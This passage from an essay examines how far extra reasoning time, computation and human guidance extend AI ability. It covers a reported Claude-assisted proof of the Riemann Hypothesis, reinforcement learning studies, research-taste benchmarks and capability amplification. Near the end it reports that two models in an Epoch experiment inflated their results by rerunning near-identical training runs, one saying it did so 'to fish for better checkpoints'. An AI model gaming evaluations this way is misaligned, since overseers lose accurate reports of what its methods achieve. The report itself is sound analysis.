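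This repeated counting is called multiplicity. You can detect it in polynomials with calculus, but nobody knew a similar method for whole numbers. Alpöge had combined two ideas in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to a similar situation in the full problem. There they considered chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, with each lift standing in for one more degree of multiplicity. For a sum over the primes and their powers up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of √*X* lifts, which is a thousand lifts when *X* is a million. Alpöge thought this would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

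An OpenAI model also contributed. Mowshowitz says Alpöge's timeline runs from October 6, when it begins with a result about Stepanov's method that OpenAI had announced, to November 16. So the main steps took about six weeks, though Alpöge had worked with Claude for months and had been learning tools for this problem since he was a student.

The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had checked, which avoided the kind of mismatch found in OpenAI's proof about the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement, dozens of people compiled the code, and several proof checkers accepted it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann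 Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists a run time of less than 28 minutes for one of these checkers.

Claude also helped with the checking. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026) reports that Claude completed one of the checkers, con-leche. The verification doesn't depend on con-leche, because checkers by other people accepted the same proof. con-leche also comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided the usual axioms of set theory are consistent.

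Removing Lean altogether would have done far more damage. Mathematicians would have had 250,000 pages that nobody could read and little reason to believe them. Losing Lean might also have prevented the discovery, if Claude relied on it to catch mistakes along the way, but it's unclear from Alpöge's account whether Claude did.

Most of the 17 million lines turned out to be unnecessary. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein, whose page *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) tracks the checks, reports that on November 25 Luke Sernau, working with Claude and some colleagues at Anthropic, posted a proof of the same five theorems (the original hypothesis and four related ones) in about 76,000 lines. Six checkers accepted it. The length of the original is therefore a poor measure of how much thinking the proof required. Sernau's group started from a complete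 proof, though, so their result doesn't show that anyone could have found the short version directly.

It is less clear what would have happened without Claude. More than 150 years of human effort had not produced a proof, but *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a rival draft of about 900 pages that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had shown to other mathematicians months earlier. If the draft turns out to be correct, Claude brought the proof forward by some months or years. But Mowshowitz reports that Masullo himself says the draft is far from ready and has a number of problems.

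### How much did Alpöge matter?

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone. Alpöge guided it for months rather than just typing "Solve Riemann" and waiting. Marcus quotes Christian Szegedy, a pioneer of AI for mathematics, as saying that Alpöge "made all the right (life) choices at the right time". Huxiu likewise reports that Sutherland called the proof a victory for humans.

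Others give the model more credit. The mathematician Olle Häggström attributes the proof to "judicious and patient prompting" of an unreleased model (*Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, Häggström, 2026), which makes Alpöge's part sound more like skilled supervision. Yates expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in mathematics (*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates, 2026).

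Alpöge's account supports both sides. He chose the approach and found the simplified setting, and he says Claude then went beyond what he could follow. He is the main witness, and he had reason to exaggerate Claude's part because he works for the company that made it, which had gone public the day before. But he had at least as much reason to exaggerate his own part, and he was unusually frank that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics in the proof. In that respect he resembles the man in Searle's room, although unlike that man he understood the plan.

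Anthropic describes the closest thing to a removal test, an earlier request to Claude that failed to resolve the hypothesis. Claude did find a related new result, which Alpöge and a colleague examined only afterwards. The failure suggests that guidance mattered, but the earlier attempt may also have used a weaker model, had less time, or lacked the OpenAI result that begins Alpöge's timeline.

OpenAI's October results showed that models don't always need such a guide. The Riemann hypothesis was much harder than most of those problems, so Marcus is probably right that Claude would not have proved it that November if someone had simply asked it to. His suggestion that the proof contains no new techniques is less convincing, because Alpöge had already described a new technique in it.

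A proper test would have run the same model three times from October 6, with the same amount of computation each time. The first run would have had no guide, the second a competent mathematician from another field, and the third a leading number theorist other than Alpöge. If the third run had succeeded, it would have shown that the system needed an expert but not Alpöge in particular. Nobody can run this test fairly with future models, because they will probably have seen the published proof during training.

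Even a perfect test would not settle who deserves the credit. People praise mathematicians partly for choosing a problem and staying with it for years, and those choices matter even if someone else could have made them. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, now has to decide whom to pay. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the institute's rules predate AI and that it has not yet decided, according to *Math*, a page of news summaries on AIAIAI.FYI.

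### What a brilliant answer reveals about the model

If ability belongs to the whole system, a brilliant character is weak evidence about what the network can do in one pass. Claude 3 Haiku got more than twice as many mathematics questions right when it reasoned first. A user who saw only the final answers couldn't tell whether they came from Haiku reasoning first or from a much stronger network answering directly. To find out, someone has to run the network without the reasoning, extra attempts and search.

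A poor result in one pass is also weak evidence about what the system can do. A Claude model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis with Alpöge guiding it, though someone who had watched Claude fail at the problem on request might have concluded that it was out of reach. Likewise, when a detective character gives a foolish answer, a better prompt or an hour of hidden reasoning might have produced a good one.

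To predict how the system will do on a new kind of problem, we need to ask which of its parts will still be useful. Marcus points out that Lean and Mathlib, which the proof relied on heavily, would be of little help in biology or business. They would also be of little help to a novelist planning a mastermind's conspiracy, even if the novelist used the same network and gave it as much time to reason.

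## How far can extra time and computation go?

More time and computation don't always lead to a better result. An author or a model may never think of the idea they need, or may think of it and not recognize that it is good. The next improvement may take more time or computation than it is worth. Some minds may also be too limited to reach certain abilities, however long they think.

### Ideas that never come up

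Selection is limited to what the model generates. Similarly, an author's list of eight solutions won't include the right one if that solution depends on something the author doesn't know, as Doyle didn't know the rules of racing.

Recent attempts to have AI agents do AI research suggest that they seldom have deep new ideas. Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave agents a research task without internet access but let them test their changes as they went. Some models did much better than others, but none found a fundamentally new method, and the ingredients that worked all resembled existing ones. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI system that made a piece of graphics-chip code more than 15% faster than the best human versions. The engineers who had set the task found its strategy similar to that of the best humans, "but executed better". People, by contrast, invented Muon, which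 cut the training time of a small language model by 21%.

The best counterexample comes from mathematics, where Claude suggested a chain of √*X* theta lifts that Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. So a model can sometimes propose something that specialists hadn't considered. A lot of good human research also combines known ingredients.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

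Training could help if it taught a model to have ideas it couldn't reach before. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning mostly doesn't do this. The paper compares models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems before the training than after it, given 128 attempts at each.

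Training can raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt while lowering its coverage, the share of problems it solves at least once in many attempts. Suppose an untrained model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, so the average success rate for a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the untrained model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

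Yue and colleagues checked whether the untrained models had just guessed well. They read the chains of thought behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school word problems the models had solved. The untrained and trained models had each solved 25 of these, and at least one chain was sound for 24 of the untrained model's problems and 23 of the trained model's. They also found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, can increase coverage.

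Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble with the hardest problems. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, none scores above or below the average, so the model learns nothing from them. When a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, this happens in about 98% of groups of 16.

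Cai and colleagues had each model attempt every problem up to 256 times, picked 20 problems near the edge of what it could solve, and trained it on a teacher model's worked solutions to them. They then used ordinary reinforcement learning, and repeated the whole cycle three times. Across five models with seven or eight billion parameters, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points. With ordinary reinforcement learning alone, it fell by 0.5 points. So training can extend what a small model can solve, but some of the new ideas probably came from the teacher, and the strongest models have no better model to learn from.

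AlphaGo Zero improved enormously without a teacher, but it had an advantage over a model working on mathematics because every game of Go has a winner. The network could learn which side did better even from a game between two weak players, whereas a thousand failed proofs may all score zero. Still, Cai and colleagues cite work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning expanded the range of problems language models could solve. This could happen if learning to solve moderately hard problems helps a model solve harder ones.

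The dispute also depends on what counts as an ability. Suppose a task has 50 steps, and training raises a model's success rate on each step from 50% to 99%. The model could already do every step, so in one sense it has learned nothing new. But its success rate on the whole task has risen from about one in a quadrillion to 60%. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with enough attempts even random tokens would eventually form a correct answer, so coverage is informative only for a practical number of attempts.

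Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* that progress had sped up on three of its four measures of capability. The best fit was a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, after which reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. But companies began using more reinforcement learning and more inference-time computation in the same few months, so we can't tell from the trend how much each contributed.

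### If P equalled NP

Even when a model generates the right idea, somebody has to recognise it. Computer scientists use the classes P and NP to compare how hard it is to find a solution with how hard it is to recognise one. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which it can *check* a proposed solution in polynomial time. One problem in NP is to find which of sixty 20-digit numbers add up to a given total. Checking an answer takes at most 59 additions, but there are more than a billion billion possible selections. Some methods are faster than trying them all, but nobody knows one that takes only polynomial time as the list and the numbers get longer.

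Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists think the reverse is false, meaning P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 didn't settle the question, because a method can be faster than exponential and still slower than any polynomial.

In *Reasons to believe* (2006), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave ten arguments for P ≠ NP. One is that if the two were equal, there would be no basic gap between solving a problem and recognising its solution, so "everyone who could appreciate a symphony would be Mozart", and everyone who could follow a step-by-step argument would be Gauss.

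The comparison with Gauss is nearly literal. A computer can quickly check a formal proof, so the problem of finding a proof of at most a given length is in NP. If P equalled NP, a computer could find such proofs in polynomial time. One of Aaronson's readers hinted that this might not help in practice, because the polynomial could have a large exponent. A method that takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps is useless even for an input of ten symbols, which would require 10¹⁰⁰ steps.

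The comparison with Mozart is looser. Another reader asked whether solving a puzzle about networks is as rich as creativity in general. Someone, apparently Aaronson, replied that the claim covers only creative work that a computer can check quickly, and conceded that Mozart is "a tougher sell" than Gauss.

Even if P = NP, using it to compose like Mozart would require a fast program that could determine from any score whether you would love the music. Nobody has one, and tastes vary between people and shift with mood and experience. The seven students who compared pairs of stories agreed with one another barely more often than chance. Even if you had a program that was nearly always right about your taste, P = NP would only give you a way to find a score that the program accepted. A search that powerful could easily land on noise that the program wrongly accepts, which would be an extreme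 case of over-optimisation.

The analogy also can't show that great music is hard to find. If P ≠ NP, some problems with easily checked answers have no fast method that works in every case, but particular cases can still be easy. Mozart evidently had a fast enough way to write symphonies.

### Judging research proposals

Research proposals fall between proofs and symphonies in how reliably they can be judged. Experts often agree on which of two proposals is better, but they have no definite test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models judge AI safety research proposals. A Claude model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs on which the researchers felt confident, and estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time.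 Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

With 92 pairs, the standard error is about five percentage points, so Fable 5 was clearly worse than people and only just distinguishable from random guessing.

The gap between 60% and 77% matters more than it seems. In the earlier calculation with normally distributed drafts, a judge whose scores have correlation *r* with true quality picks the better of two random drafts with probability

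1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

A judge that is right 60% of the time therefore has *r* ≈ 0.31, and one that is right 77% of the time has *r* ≈ 0.75. The weaker judge would need 100 proposals to choose from to do as well as the stronger one does with four. The real difference may be smaller, because Baig and colleagues selected pairs that people easily agreed on, and the experts' preferences may be wrong.

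Models can do better when they can measure the result. Sherburn (2026) found in *TasteVal* that a model can beat experts at choosing experiments. On eight open-ended problems in AI research, the model being tested decided what to try next and a separate coding agent carried it out. The best expert on each problem needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computation as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). But Sherburn supplied the problem and a score to improve, and Opus saw the outcome of each experiment before designing the next. In *TASTE*, a model has to judge a proposal before anyone has carried it out.

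Models seem to be worse at choosing a good question than at designing a study to answer one. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports that the newest models design better studies than a leading political scientist's published ones but mostly fail to pick better questions. In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), six models read research published up to 2025 and proposed what to do next. Their proposals matched the broad directions that researchers took in 2026 but matched the concrete approaches much less well. Matching is only a rough test of quality, since an excellent idea that nobody else had would score badly.

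People aren't very reliable judges of proposals either. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) compared models' scores with experts' scores for 2,267 British grant applications. The average correlation between two reviewers' rankings was only 0.24. The best model predicted a single reviewer's ranking almost as well, with a correlation of 0.19. Members of the final funding panels agreed with each other more, with a correlation of 0.38, but the model's correlation with them was only 0.14.

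### What each further gain costs

When selection does work, each further success tends to cost more than the last. Suppose again that a model's success rates on a large set of problems are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Problems that have already defeated it *n* times are mostly hard ones, and the chance that the next attempt at one of them succeeds is

1/(*n* + 2).

If each attempt costs a dollar and a verifier shows which problems remain unsolved, solving another problem costs about $12 after ten failed attempts at each, $102 after a hundred and $1,002 after a thousand. If the program also keeps retrying the problems it has already solved, solving another one after a hundred rounds costs about $10,300.

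Qu (2026) notes in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* that checking often takes up the largest share of the extra computation when a search considers many steps. Qu's system first discards steps that break simple rules, then ranks the rest with a learned score and makes more checks where the choice is uncertain. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it was more accurate than best-of-*n*, majority voting and beam search while making 44% fewer calls to the verifier, so a fixed amount of computation can achieve more than the simplest methods suggest.

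Vals AI's *RSI Index* lists what leading models cost on research tasks. In one task, an agent has 24 hours of experiments on a single graphics chip to make a compressed text and the program that unpacks it as small as possible in total.

| Model | Size in bits per byte | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.2505 | $443 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.3120 | $455 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.3476 | $113 |
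| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.3560 | $274 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.3748 | $113 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.3902 | $293 |

Fable 5.2 cost almost four times as much as Gemini 4 Argon and made the file 7% smaller. But these are different models at different prices, so the table doesn't show what any one of them would gain from a larger budget. Opus 5.5 cost slightly more than Fable 5.2 and did worse, so more spending doesn't guarantee a better result.

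Rising costs limit extra computation less than they seem to, because a result that is expensive today can be cheap a year later. AlphaGo Zero's network learned to play in one pass many moves that had once required a search. GPT-6 Astra immediately answers questions that earlier models could answer only after reasoning. Extra computation can also be cheaper than human labour. In Sherburn's test, Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts did.

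How much money is worth spending on computation depends on the result. Leech and colleagues estimate that one of OpenAI's October results cost $100 to $1,000. That is very little for an open problem in mathematics, even allowing for the many problems on which the model made no progress. A novelist might not pay that much for one line of dialogue, although several months of the novelist's own time would cost far more.

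### Can long enough deliberation reach any ability?

A fast but limited mind might reach any ability with unlimited time to think. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a version of this possibility in *Capability amplification* (2016). He wanted a way to turn a weak system *A* into a better one, *A*⁺, by using *A* many times. For example, suppose *A* can't directly answer whether table salt or sugar is more soluble in water. You could ask it how to measure solubility, then how much of each substance dissolves in a litre. It answers 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, so *A*⁺ can reply that sugar is about six times as soluble.

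Developers can then train a new, fast system *B* to do at most as well as *A*⁺, and amplify *B* in turn. Christiano calls *C* *reachable* from *A* if a chain of such steps leads from *A* to *C*. AlphaGo Zero's training repeated these steps.

If amplification can't reach some systems, Christiano says there is an *obstruction*, a line that no amount of amplification can cross. In his example of a provable obstruction, a person's brain contains a random rule that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of bits, and the only way to learn the answer for a string is to read it to the person at one bit per second. If each amplification lasts at most *N* seconds, nobody can find the person's answer for a string of *N* + 1 bits. More copies of the person wouldn't help, because none of them would have time to hear the whole string. This obstruction is harmless if the answers are arbitrary, but it would matter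 if they contained knowledge about how to act effectively.

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano asks whether enough copies of a limited reasoner could form an arbitrarily smart group or would get stuck. The best argument for a threshold between the two cases comes from computing. A machine with a few basic operations and enough memory can run any program, given time, but a simple pocket calculator can't, however fast it is. Minds might divide in the same way. Those above the threshold would differ only in speed and memory and could eventually work out anything that any mind can, while those below it never could, like Vinge's dog after a thousand subjective years.

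Christiano points out that if people are above the threshold, you could in principle record a person's answers to a huge number of simple questions and produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour just by looking up those answers enough times. He doesn't claim it is established that people are above the threshold. *Towards formalizing universality* leaves open whether some kinds of reasoning work but people fundamentally can't understand them.

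In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky replies roughly that speed and numbers don't replace understanding. He imagines workers who start with only arithmetic and each work for one day, long enough to learn some algebra. He asks how they could ever invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way to train neural networks that depends on calculus. They could follow instructions that add up to a smarter program, but then the understanding would be in the program rather than in the workers, who would be like an immortal dog trained to operate a computer by hand. He doubts that people of below-average intelligence who each lived for one day would even invent the wheel.

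He also imagines a network that plays Go a little better the longer it runs, but only up to a point. Training a new network to imitate the improved play and running it for longer doesn't help if nothing outside the network shows who won. AlphaGo Zero could keep improving because the rules of Go always determined the winner.

Christiano agrees that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for an unlimited time. But he expects that people, even with only a short time each, would eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions we face. He thinks the real disagreement is about how finely people can divide intellectual work, and suggests settling it by experiment. He had already described a hard case, in which a team of people who have never learned calculus has to write a good textbook on general relativity, with each person working for one day. They can pass on notes,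 but somebody still has to write each sentence, and perhaps no single worker could understand the subject in a day.

Human history partly supports Christiano's view. No individual could have gone from counting to general relativity in one lifetime, but many generations managed it by writing things down. However, each generation also spent years learning what earlier ones had written. So even if notes can hold any amount of knowledge, someone may need to absorb a lot of it at once to take the next step. That would give a novelist, who can study for years, an advantage over a model whose parameters stay the same while its notes grow.

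Running Deep Blue's program on paper would produce brilliant chess, but somebody first had to write the program. An author who can only follow instructions can write a character who plays brilliant moves if a better mind supplies the instructions, but would learn little about why the moves are good.

Some evidence suggests that longer thinking can make up for a weaker model, at least when the two models are fairly close in ability. Clark, who writes a newsletter on AI, describes a test in which an agent designs experiments to measure how an unknown material conducts heat. When the simulator used to interpret the experiments left out some of the physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings, but the weaker Claude 5.5 models recovered at their highest reasoning settings. A much weaker model might never recover, however long it reasoned.

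Long deliberation also helps much more if a model can build on its earlier attempts. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a benchmark based on a complex board game, which suggests that AI still struggles to learn from experience.

### Trying to rediscover a training method

Epoch ran a more direct test of what expensive experimentation can achieve. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a way of training language models that would match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Each could use 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time, worth thousands of dollars.

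On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after Owen and Bye adjusted for this. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from random variation. Fable 5 said it did its reruns "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). If ten runs of a useless method differ only by chance, the best will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, as with the best of ten drafts, so more computation can make the method look better without improving it.

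Epoch then tried newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with a method based on a partial version of SDPO, but still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments, perhaps because the method works only when implemented well. Fable 5 also failed to match the original when Epoch gave it the paper's text, so inventing the method was only part of the difficulty.

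The test was harsh in that Epoch picked SDPO from the successes of a whole research community, and plenty of human researchers with the same budget would also have failed to match it. Owen and Bye say that progress has been exceptionally fast and plan to repeat the test. The test used only one human method and one size of budget, so it can't show whether the models lacked computation or ideas. Giving the same models 300 hours and then 30,000 would help to show which they lacked. If their real gains stopped growing well before the budget ran out, more computation alone would be unlikely to let them match SDPO.
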